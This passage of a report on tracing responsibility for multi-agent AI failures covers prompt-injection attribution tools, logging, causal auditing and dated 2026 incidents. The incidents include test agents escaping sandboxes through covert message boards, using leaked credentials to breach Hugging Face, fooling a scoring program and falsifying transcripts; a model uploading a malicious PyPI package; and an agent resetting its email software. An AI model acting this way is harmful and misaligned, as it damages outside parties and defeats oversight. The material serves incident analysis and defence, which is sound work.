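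Even a fully controlled system can be hard to restore to an earlier state. Shen and colleagues compared every replayed result with the recorded one and could reproduce only 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 contained commands that printed random values or others that could change between runs.

A restored state may also be incomplete even when it looks right. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then ran a fixed script from restored copies of each state. The saved states were identical by the usual technical check, and five copies of each state always behaved alike. But the copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position of the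 random-number generator that decided which tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

The errors did not change the final grade in any of these cases, and none involved a language model, so the effect of such errors on real studies is unknown. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should always compare a restored run with an uninterrupted one. They found no published measurement of this kind for DoVer, CausalFlow or *Causal Agent Replay*.

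### The agent that continues

A replay measures what a particular agent would have done next. When Naagarajan and Streif changed only the model on the same airline tasks, the share of failures with a confirmed decisive step fell from 35.3% to zero. Shen and colleagues found that the number of steps an agent has left also affects the result. When they restored the full step allowance for each continuation, the step with the largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only 6 of 10 runs.

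An investigator who begins work months after a loss may be unable to rerun the chain with the same models. Model providers update and withdraw them, and the orchestrator that paid on Monday may no longer exist. A newer one that phones every supplier would prevent the loss in replays from almost any starting point, so the wrong record would seem to have done little harm. An older, more careless one would make the loss look certain from 09:02. Even if well conducted, neither replay would establish how likely the loss was in the original chain.

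### Repairable and blameworthy steps

A failure can follow a sound decision. Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026), in *MAGMA-GEN*, restart simulated robots from the same state with the same disturbances, so that luck affects the original action and its replacement equally. They point out that a robot may rightly decide to pick something up and then fail to grip it. A different decision might have avoided the failure, but the original decision was still valid. Similarly, an orchestrator might check an account number properly, pay by transfer and lose the money through a fault at the bank. A replay in which it paid by cheque would succeed, even though paying by transfer was not a mistake.

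The party best placed to repair a run may also have had no duty to do so. If the bank's clerk had telephoned the company at 14:00, the money would probably have been safe, so a replay that added the call would get a very high repair score. That score would not show that the clerk did anything wrong by leaving the transfer alone.

The opposite error is also possible. In the version of the case where two record services are wrong, a replay that changed one step at a time would give both services a score of zero, even though each might have broken a promise to its customers to verify account changes.

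## Tracing one agent's action back to another agent's tool output

After a real loss, an investigator often can't rerun the chain and has only the records each company kept. The investigator has to use them to connect the orchestrator's payment at 09:05 to a number that the record service gave to a different agent. The records need to show who delegated what to whom, what each agent received, what the tool returned and on whose authority the agent called it. Researchers have tested several ways of making this connection, nearly always by planting a fault or an attack in a test system and checking whether a method finds it. The damage in these tests is simulated, and the results may not carry over to deployed systems, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

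### What the record must contain

An action can appear in a log without the details needed to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a database call but neither the query nor the data that came back. They therefore measure coverage and fidelity separately. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the share of necessary details kept for each recorded action. If the specialist's log contained only "record service called, 09:01, success", its coverage would be complete, but nobody could tell from it that the service had returned a wrong number.

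One missing log field can make a class of rules impossible to check. Suppose the company did require a person to approve any payment to a new account. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't determine whether anyone broke the rule, however many events the log contains. The log may also need to include failed attempts. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. A log of only sent emails would make the second version look routine.

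Nian and colleagues also measure how well a record connects an action to the parties behind it. The responsibility chain of an action runs from the party that carried it out back to the party that originally asked for it. They define two measures:

attribution completeness = relevant actions whose whole chain is recoverable / all relevant actions

attribution chain depth = average number of parties recovered per relevant action

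In the payment case, the chain for the lookup is the specialist, the orchestrator and the company, and the chain for the payment is the orchestrator and the company. If the specialist's log doesn't show who sent the request, the investigator recovers only the specialist for the lookup, but both parties for the payment. Completeness is 1/2 and depth is 1.5, compared with 2.5 for a perfect record. Recovery stops at the first gap, so depth would still be 1.5 if the log named the company but not the orchestrator.

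A single chain can't fully explain the loss, because the loss required both the service's answer and the orchestrator's order. For such cases, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network that links two components when the output of one influenced the action of the other. A complete trace then requires knowing these influences, which ordinary logs don't record.

The record also has to be trustworthy. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels:

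- no protection;
- a log to which people can add entries but not delete or reorder them;
- a log in which a code links each entry to the one before, so that any change breaks the sequence;
- a log with digital signatures, which outsiders can verify for themselves.

The strongest level can add little delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run, produced signed records with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But Aegis recorded only the agent that made each call and its session, not the full chain of delegation behind the call.

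If there are no logs, the text may still contain evidence. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text to the correct agent. After the testers removed all the agents' identifiers, it identified the agent 22–24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method recovers the order of passages in the final text but not who communicated with whom, so it could not connect the specialist to the record service.

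### Parent entries and delegation tokens

Software engineers already have a way to follow one request through many programs, called distributed tracing. Each operation gets an identifier, and its log entry also contains the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. For the payment, these links form a tree:

- The orchestrator handles the payment task.
  - The specialist finds the bank details.
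    - The record service looks up the supplier.
  - The orchestrator orders the payment.

An investigator can tell from the tree that the service did its lookup on the orchestrator's behalf. But the lookup and the payment are on separate branches, and nothing in the tree shows that the payment used the lookup's result, because parent links record who started an operation, not how its output was used. Du and Chen add that ordinary tracing doesn't prove who wrote an entry or that the trace is complete.

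A different kind of record shows whose authority an agent acted on. An agent that calls a service usually presents a token, a piece of data that proves it has permission. Under the OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard, published in 2020, an agent can trade one token for another that names both the party it acts for and the agent itself, called the current actor. The entry for the current actor can contain an entry for the previous actor, and so on back along the chain. The specialist's token could therefore name the company as the party it acts for, the specialist as current actor and the orchestrator as previous actor. Under the standard, previous actors are listed only for information, and the record service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow the call.

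Nested tokens would fill the gap in the specialist's log because they record who requested the lookup. They would not help explain the loss, since the token would be the same whether the service returned the right number or the wrong one. Nian and colleagues similarly criticise newer tokens designed for AI agents for covering the moment of authorisation but not what the agent does afterwards.

### Putting events in order when clocks disagree

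The record service's fast clock puts the wrong answer at 09:06, a minute after the payment it led to. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, showed how to order such events without trusting any clock in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). He defined a relation called "happened before" with three rules:

1. If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
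2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If A happened before B, and B happened before C, then A happened before C.

If neither of two events happened before the other, they are concurrent, and the messages give no reason to put either one first.

The service sent its answer before the specialist received it. The specialist received it before reporting the number, and the orchestrator received the report before ordering the payment. By the third rule, the wrong answer happened before the payment, whatever the clocks showed.

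Lamport also described counters that respect this order. Each party adds one to its counter at every event and includes the current value in every message. On receiving a message, it moves its own counter past the value in the message if necessary. In the payment case, the counters would give this result, with the missing even numbers belonging to the receipts:

| Event | Time in that party's log | Counter |
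|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator sends the request | 09:00 | 1 |
| The specialist calls the service | 09:01 | 3 |
| The service returns the wrong number | 09:06 | 5 |
| The specialist reports the number | 09:03 | 7 |
| The orchestrator orders the payment | 09:05 | 9 |

A lower counter doesn't prove that one event came before another. An unrelated agent in another company could reach 4 at any time of day. The counters also can't show how long anything took, so an investigator has to go back to the clocks and correct them to find out whether the bank still had time to stop the transfer. And the method covers only messages that somebody recorded. Lamport pointed out that if a person makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend who makes another request elsewhere, the system may put the second request first.

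### Why order and matching data do not prove influence

"Happened before" means only that one event *could* have affected another. Everything the orchestrator read before 09:05 on Monday happened before the payment, including any messages unrelated to the supplier.

Matching data is better evidence. If the payment order contains the same long account number as the service's answer, the match is probably not a coincidence. But the orchestrator might also have had that number in its notes from an earlier task, in which case the match wouldn't show which copy it used. A tool's output can also influence an action without leaving matching data. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page containing hidden instructions and later clears its own memory because of them. The command that clears the memory has no parameters to compare with the page.

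That example is an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions that someone hid in material it reads. Most methods for testing influence come from research on these attacks. Two from 2025 look for the passages in a model's context that led to its answer. *TracLLM* divides the context into groups of passages, estimates how much each group contributed to the answer, and keeps splitting the highest-scoring groups until only a few passages are left. This requires running the model many times and can take minutes for a single answer. *AttnTrace* uses attention weights, numbers inside the model that reflect how strongly it draws on each part of its input. It averages the highest weights in each passage and repeats the calculation on random samples of the context, because similar passages can otherwise divide the attention between them. In its developers' tests with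 planted instructions and false documents, it was faster and more accurate than *TracLLM*. However, the investigator must be able to inspect the model's internal workings to use it.

Either method might find the wrong account number in the specialist's report. The investigator would then have to repeat the search in the specialist's context to reach the record service's answer. Yao and colleagues see a related weakness in such methods. When one attack causes several actions, the methods can connect a web page to the last action but don't reconstruct the steps in between.

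### Separating the user's request from what the agent read

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests each tool call before it runs. The test is based on the premise that a user's request is normally enough to explain why an agent acts, while web pages and emails supply the facts it needs. In a prompt injection, the outside material also supplies the reason for the action.

AttriGuard uses a form of counterfactual replay during the run. Whenever an agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard has it choose its next action again, with the same history of earlier actions but an altered version of what it has read. The alteration weakens anything that works as an instruction and is meant to keep the facts. AttriGuard uses several strengths of alteration, since a weak one may leave the attack in place and a strong one may remove information the task needs. If the call disappears or changes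 substantially, AttriGuard treats it as the product of an injection. It compares calls by meaning, because a model may phrase the same call differently on another attempt.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models on two existing collections of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and compared it with 13 other defences. No fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard. The agents completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks and used about twice as much text. Another defence, CaMeL, also stopped every fixed attack, but reduced task completion by about 20% and used about five times as much text. Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked and could keep revising their attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time against one model. They succeeded 29.5% to 82% of the time against other defences that had done well on the fixed attacks.

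AttriGuard would probably have let the $40,000 payment through. The company had asked for a payment to the supplier, and the record service's answer contained only an account number, with no instruction to weaken. The orchestrator would have ordered the same payment on the second attempt. In that sense the company's request explains the payment, even though the loss depended on the account number. AttriGuard excludes similar cases from its aims, where the user has authorised outside material to fully determine a critical detail and an attacker can change that material. Its test can help show why an agent acted, but it isn't designed to find where a false fact came from.

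### Reconstructing an injection from the log

AgentTracer, the system that Yao and colleagues built, starts after the event, from a tool call that somebody has found suspicious. It works backwards in four stages:

1. Find the call in the log and select the part of the log between it and the user's preceding request.
2. Use the agent's written reasoning to connect each successful call to the material on which the agent based it.
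3. Compare each call with what the user's request allowed, looking at the action, its target and any conditions.
4. Follow the unauthorised calls back to their start. If they start with outside material, report that material as the source of the attack, and the log line where it entered the agent's context as the entry point.

The entry point establishes when the incident began, and the list of later calls shows what else needs repair. In the web page example, an investigator who started from the cleared memory would learn that the agent had earlier given an attacker access to the user's account.

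Yao and colleagues collected logs of successful attacks from two test collections, marked the entry point and the malicious calls by hand, and sampled 300 logs from each. They mixed these with records of 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls, so ordinary calls outnumbered the about three calls in each attack by roughly 3,000 to one.

| | AgentDyn | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 98.7% | 96.0% |
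| Correct entry point | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Malicious calls recovered | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Recovered calls that were malicious | 91.1% | 96.0% |

Yao and colleagues report that AgentTracer located the entry point 18–54% more accurately than existing methods. Some of its errors came from misreading the agent's reasoning, for example when the agent used two names for the same thing.

AgentTracer's dependence on written reasoning may be a bigger problem outside the laboratory. He and colleagues warn that an agent under an attacker's influence can invent a plausible justification for its actions, so they avoid relying on its explanations. AgentTracer reads reasoning the agent wrote during the run, not an explanation it gave afterwards, but that reasoning could be misleading too. The tests also included only successful attacks that led to visible tool calls.

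Under these rules, AgentTracer could report an innocent mistake as an attack. If it classified the $40,000 as having gone to an unauthorised recipient, it would trace the payment back to the record service's answer, which is outside material, and report an injection. If a clerk had simply mistyped the number on Friday, AgentTracer would still report an injection, with the correct entry point of 09:02 but the wrong explanation.

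### A record in which agents cite their reasons

Audita, Du and Chen's auditing system, tries to make influence part of the record. Every message between agents, machines or human supervisors has five parts:

- its author;
- its content;
- references to the earlier messages that it acts on;
- the change in the world, or in the work, that the author expects it to produce;
- a digital signature.

A recorder collects the messages in batches. For each batch, it publishes a code calculated from the messages and linked to the previous code, so other parties can detect later changes. Audita then sorts the evidence into messages that pass every check, messages that fail a check, and missing messages that another message or a receipt mentions.

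The references matter most for tracing. An author cites a message to state that it acted because of that message. In the payment case, the orchestrator's order would cite the specialist's report, which would cite the service's answer, so an investigator could connect them without relying on clocks or matching numbers. Citations can still be false or incomplete. A language model may be unable to identify which parts of its context affected its output, and an attacker can deliberately cite an innocent agent's message to make that agent appear to have influenced the attacker's action.

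Audita therefore treats the citations as a starting point. It first discards commands whose expected effect never reached the outcome. It grades the rest with the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation, then reruns the events without each proposed cause and drops any cause whose removal doesn't change the outcome. The reruns are exact only if the models and software are fixed. With commercial models that run on a provider's computers, Audita can give only a statistical estimate.

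Du and Chen take the four elements of each party's verdict from negligence law: the duties it had, whether it breached them, whether it was a cause, and what harm resulted. A party can therefore breach a duty without affecting the outcome, or vice versa.

The operator has to define the harm as a condition that becomes true at a certain time. For the payment, the company could choose "money has been sent to a wrong account", which became true at 09:05, or "the company can no longer recall the money", which became true at 17:00. Audita would then trace the causes of whichever event the company chose. It can't handle harm that builds up gradually without crossing a threshold.

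### How well Audita assigned responsibility

Du and Chen first tested the system on school mathematics problems, so the outcomes were task failures. A planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on each problem. They planted faults in three sets of 480 runs and used reruns to check the labels. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were both responsible. The aggregator shared responsibility because it had a duty to combine the answers correctly, and doing so would have prevented the failure.

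They measured error by adding up the differences between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model naming a culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley shares | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The comparison gives Audita an advantage, because Du and Chen defined the correct result in terms of duties and degrees of responsibility, which Audita calculates. Without its duties, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time. On runs by the weakest of the three models they tried, Shapley shares were more accurate than Audita, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

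When Du and Chen applied a reduced version to the 184 recorded runs in Who&When, which they couldn't rerun, the advantage disappeared. The reduced version named the labelled agent in 40.8% of runs and the labelled step in 32.1%. The same language model, used as a judge in three different ways, scored 41% to 51% for the agent and 26% to 34% for the step.

They also built CulpaBench, a collection of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility where people work near robots. A typical accident occurs when a robot comes within half a metre of a person, so these incidents are closer to harm than a wrong answer is, although nobody was hurt. To set the correct answer, Du and Chen reran the simulation without particular commands and calculated each party's degree of responsibility with a separate program. They then tested each of five situations 300 times:

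| Situation | Audita | Language-model judge | One change at a time | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands, either enough to cause the accident | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| The same messages, but a lock stops the second command | 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A halt stops a dangerous command, and a later one causes the accident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A supervisor never sends a required halt | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
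| Agents faithfully pass on another agent's error | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

A detector that picked out the most unusual message did worst, with an average error of 0.90. Audita had a complete record and an exact simulation here, so its perfect scores don't show that it would find the right party after a real accident.

The comparison methods' failures may be more informative. The first two situations produce identical text, so no method that reads only the text can be right about both. In 300 accidents that nobody had caused, the judges always named someone, even though they were told they could answer "none". In 74 other incidents, a robot struck a worker because a supervisor had failed to send a halt before maintenance. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs unless the supervisor was on the list of candidates. An investigator who gives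 a model only a list of agents that acted on Monday may get a similar result.

Du and Chen based the situations on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none of those accidents had two causes that were each sufficient on their own, and only one involved an error passed down a chain. They included the chains because AI systems delegate so much. CulpaBench therefore can't be used to estimate how often each situation occurs.

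They also attacked the records. Forged entries had no effect on the signed version, but in an unsigned copy they made an innocent party look responsible in all 450 attempts. When entries were deleted, Audita reported a wider range of possible responsibility and named the author of each missing message. When the agents carried out 31% of their coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita could not detect 0.157 of the responsibility, but it didn't assign that share to anyone else. The calculation takes about one second with eight possible causes and about a minute with 14.

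Audita would probably find that the payment had several causes but that no one was culpable. The specialist passed on what it had received, the service's answer matched its own records, and the orchestrator had no duty to check. If the company had registered a duty to check, the orchestrator would be culpable for the same events. When Du and Chen changed only the registered duties in their tests, the findings about culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They also prove that where honest mistakes are possible, no rule based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed their duties and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm.

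### Reports that already name a culprit

When a chain crosses several companies, an auditor may have to work from reports the agents wrote, which often include an opinion about what went wrong. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, studied the effect of that opinion. Six agents handled successive stages of a supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods in a shop. The stages belonged to one, three or six companies, depending on the run. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five stages, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. Each agent reported any problem it noticed and where it suspected the problem had begun. A different language model then read the reports and named a stage as the origin.

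The auditing model named a stage that some agent had already suggested in 95% of cases. Arslan then deleted only the line with the suspected origin and left everything else in the reports unchanged. The table shows how often the auditing model found the true origin:

| Agents that wrote the reports | Was the true origin among their suggestions? | With the suggestions | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
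| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, so wrong suggestions made the auditor much less accurate than chance. When it read the original documents instead of the GPT-4.1 Mini agents' reports, it found the true origin in 60.3% of the cases where those agents had all been wrong, so its low accuracy wasn't due to a lack of ability.

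Deleting the line also removes correct suggestions, which help the auditor. At these rates, deleting it improves overall accuracy only if the agents' suggestions are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they were wrong in 27% of cases, and the auditor's overall accuracy rose only from 63.2% to 63.5%. For GPT-4.1 Mini, they were wrong in 59.5% of cases, and overall accuracy rose from 26.0% to 35.5%.

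Arslan repeated the test with two stronger auditing models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Removing wrong suggestions raised their accuracy by 8.5 to 39 percentage points. In a second simulated chain, where different suppliers built and tested software, the gains were 47.7 and 61.1 points, and removing correct suggestions did not clearly reduce accuracy. It is therefore fairly well established that wrong suggestions reduce accuracy in these settings, but the effect of removing correct ones varies. Both chains were artificial, and each defective run had a single planted fault, so a real investigation with several faults might go differently.

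The auditing model mostly passed on the agents' judgements instead of checking them, including when nothing was wrong. It accused nobody in the 7,996 defect-free runs where every agent stayed silent. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditing model named an innocent party in 34.4% of the runs with GPT-4.1 Mini and 62.6% of those with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Signatures would not solve this problem, since a signed report can contain a sincere but mistaken suspicion. If the specialist's supplier wrote on Thursday that the bank had probably misdirected the $40,000, an auditing model might well agree, and a second report based on the first would make it look as if two parties had independently reached the same mistaken conclusion. Audita avoids part of the problem by using only a party's own messages and what it had received to judge whether it breached a duty. Arslan suggests the simpler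 precaution of keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an auditor can work without the conclusions.

### What an incident report should include

Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that public information is usually not enough to explain an incident involving an agent. They group possible causes into features of the system, such as its training data; the circumstances it ran in, such as a prompt injection; and errors in how the agent understood or carried out the task. They recommend giving investigators the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used to help distinguish these causes.

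For the payment, the logs would include the orchestrator's request, the specialist's full exchange with the record service and the report that came back, with identifiers linking each message to its reply. The system documentation would show which models were running and who had allowed payments without a check. The information about tools would cover how the record service verifies a changed account number and when it last changed this one. The date of that change could lead the investigator to Friday's entry, which none of the agents' logs would contain.

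Some of this material is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan distinguish what a report should contain from what developers and operators should keep and give to investigators on request. The company could report the time of the payment and the source of the number, and keep the supplier's bank details and the complete trace for investigators.

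## How real incidents of 2026 were dated

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into the systems of outside organisations. These organisations had no part in the tests, so the incidents count as harm rather than task failure. Neither case involved a commercial chain in which an orchestrator delegates to a specialist that calls a tool, but both are useful here because each has several possible dates, and the developers, victims and reporters didn't all choose the same one.

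### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep it off the internet and apart from other agents. But the agents shared a store of software packages and began using it to leave each other messages. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes how the agents reached the internet, found leaked passwords and access keys, and entered part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and datasets.

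| Stage | Date (UTC) |
|---|---|
| Set-up | 7 July: OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| First unauthorised act | 8 July, 00:06: agents reach the public internet |
| Harm | 11 July, 04:38: first confirmed leak of confidential data from Hugging Face; the intrusion continues until 13 July |
| Discovery | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI on 20 July |
| Disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |

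OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July. In the opening of its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face dates only its detection of the intrusion, to "earlier this week". Its later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. But in a passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company put the time inside its own infrastructure at only about two and a half days.

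These figures are consistent. The last recovered action came just under two and a half days after the first leak on 11 July. In the two days before that leak, the agents were using other organisations' systems to get there. One of those systems belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and agents were running their own code on it by 08:30 on 9 July. OpenAI had lost the use of the package store even earlier, late on 4 July, when heavy traffic from its agents put it out of service. A form that records only one date of harm would therefore also need to name the victim.

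### Accounts that start in May

Reporters preferred earlier dates. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* begins in May, when the behaviour behind the breach first emerged. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on signs that OpenAI missed before July.

OpenAI's table of events goes back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to the package store. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note there asking others to upload it. By 26 May, more than six weeks before the July intrusion, agents had reached the internet and used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the two incidents are connected, and that the May activity took place in unrelated research work.

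The May and July dates can both be right if a habit of improvising ways to communicate began in the spring and the harm began on 11 July. The July agents could not have read the May notes, because OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package store on 6 July and says that this erased the old messages. A link through training is more plausible. The research model that carried out most of the attack had been in training while the earlier message board existed. OpenAI's review of its training records found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and OpenAI thinks this probably made them think of a message board more readily in July.

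The account depends on OpenAI's analysis of its own training runs. OpenAI brought in two outside investigators from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their work did not cover training. METR had argued that a full investigation should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

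Two human decisions between May and July may matter more than either date to someone trying to prevent a repeat. The first followed an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. OpenAI's staff connected the alert to a test whose agents were using the package store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The second came after the outage, when OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its security tests on 7 July. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, though it adds that this is clear with hindsight.

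### When OpenAI discovered the incident

OpenAI learned about the incident in stages. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed messages between agents. On 5 July, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access to the package store, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe.

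On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate agents that were attacking its internal systems, in activity that OpenAI says did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise. During the investigation, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible for the compromise.

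OpenAI therefore discovered a break-in to its own software on 5 July, knew of the harm to Hugging Face by 17 July, and connected the harm to its agents on 20 July. Any of these could count as discovery, depending on what the organisation has to have learned. (A legal reporting deadline has to specify which one starts the clock.)

### Which agent influenced which

The outside investigators published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could trace one sequence of events from a question to the harm. The agents chose the names themselves.

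| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 identifies a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, then posts about it on the board |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | 38148c finds working credentials and posts them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | 38148c obtains confidential data from a Hugging Face server |
| Later that morning | CURRENT repeats this and posts the result; MARB051 drops other work to organise the effort |
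| 11 July, about 16:00 | JAN183411 runs commands on a Hugging Face server |

This looks like the payment case, but PHASEONE10841 had not delegated anything to a particular agent. Wijk and colleagues think 38148c probably took the task from MARB051, because it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to report to "MARB". They added this detail after leaving OpenAI's premises, so they could not confirm it. They report that 38148c found two working credentials, while OpenAI reports 14.

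It is also unclear whether the attack would have happened without that discovery. Other agents were looking for credentials at the same time, and agents in May had found six credentials without using this board. If another agent would soon have found some, 38148c's post fails the but-for test for the attack as a whole, although it did supply credentials to later agents.

Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts to find out who wrote 100 randomly chosen messages. They found the exact action that produced the message for 93, only the agent for six, and neither for one. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent saw the date. When they hid known times and estimated each from its neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Estimates are least reliable near the start and end of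 a run, where known times are scarce.

Knowing who wrote each message, and in what order, does not establish who influenced whom. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and another agent created one about five hours later. In its written reasoning, the second agent treated the mailbox as a new idea, and Wijk and colleagues think it invented the mailbox independently. The earliest clear copying they found came about eight hours after that, when an agent inspected someone else's mailbox and wrote that it would use "this new convention". A log of messages alone would have shown the order of the three mailboxes but not which agent had copied another.

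The same written reasoning gives some idea of why agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. It classified 97 as wanting information about the program that would score their test or access to it, 21 as wanting to help other agents, and 25 as having a direct assignment or taking a share of divided work. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents read about an opportunity and took it, so an investigator who looked only for instructions would miss most of the influence.

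PHASEONE[big], whose full name OpenAI redacted, gave the most conspicuous orders but was not the main coordinator of the attack. It sent around a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Most of its assignments concerned ways to fool the scoring program. The agents that coordinated the attack included JAN183411 and LILY.

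Two problems with the records limit these findings. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted response. Agents then began signing messages so that others could verify the sender, but most of the attack was over by then. Agents had also learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found falsified parts in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, and all the cases they found were small, obvious tests. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

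### A software package that ran on 15 outside systems

In one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model found a document telling developers to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real registry. Sophos' *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* describes the test environment as the intended target, but anyone could download the package for about an hour, and it reached 15 outside systems.

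| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Set-up | A security test that was meant to be sealed off from the internet |
| First unauthorised act | The model uploads the package, on a date the AI Incident Database does not use |
| Harm | Within about an hour of publication, as the package runs on 15 outside systems |
| Discovery | 24 July, during Anthropic's review of past tests |
| Disclosure | 27 July to the affected organisations; 30 July to the public |

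The model uploaded the package once, and the effects on other people's machines depended on when each one downloaded it. One of these machines was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to analyse them. On Davidson's account of action, the model's act (if software can act at all) was the upload, wherever the damage occurred. If the harm is the running of hostile code on someone else's computer, there were 15 harms, each with its own time and place. They all occurred within about an hour, so dating the incident by the harm instead of the act would hardly change the date.

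The delay before discovery is a bigger difficulty. PyPI's automated defences removed the package, which stopped further downloads, but Anthropic did not learn from this that its model was responsible. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing its transcripts. It identified this incident and two others the next day. On 27 July it notified its testing partner, Irregular, and tried to notify the three affected organisations, but reached only two.

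Anthropic organises its account of its response around the review. The Associated Press story *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) uses the public announcement on 30 July as its news date. The package did not run on the date of either the review or the announcement.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The third case concerns the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The reported dates are these:

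| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Access to the portal | 18 June |
| Harm | Depends on what the access exposed |
| Discovery by OpenAI | August |
| Notice to the Australian government | 10 September |

The notice came exactly 12 weeks after the access. OpenAI had known for at least ten days by then, and possibly almost six weeks. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. A victim that learns of an incident from the developer must rely on the developer for the earlier dates, at least until it searches its own records.

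The three dates don't show whether anyone was harmed. If the access exposed patients' records, the harm probably began on 18 June. If it exposed nothing private, the event might be only a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

### A staged case with three parties

*Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) describes tests in which researchers gave several agents their own email accounts and let people other than the owners make requests. One of these people emailed an agent a secret and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it reset its email software. The message stayed on the email provider's server, and the agent's owner lost a working email set-up.

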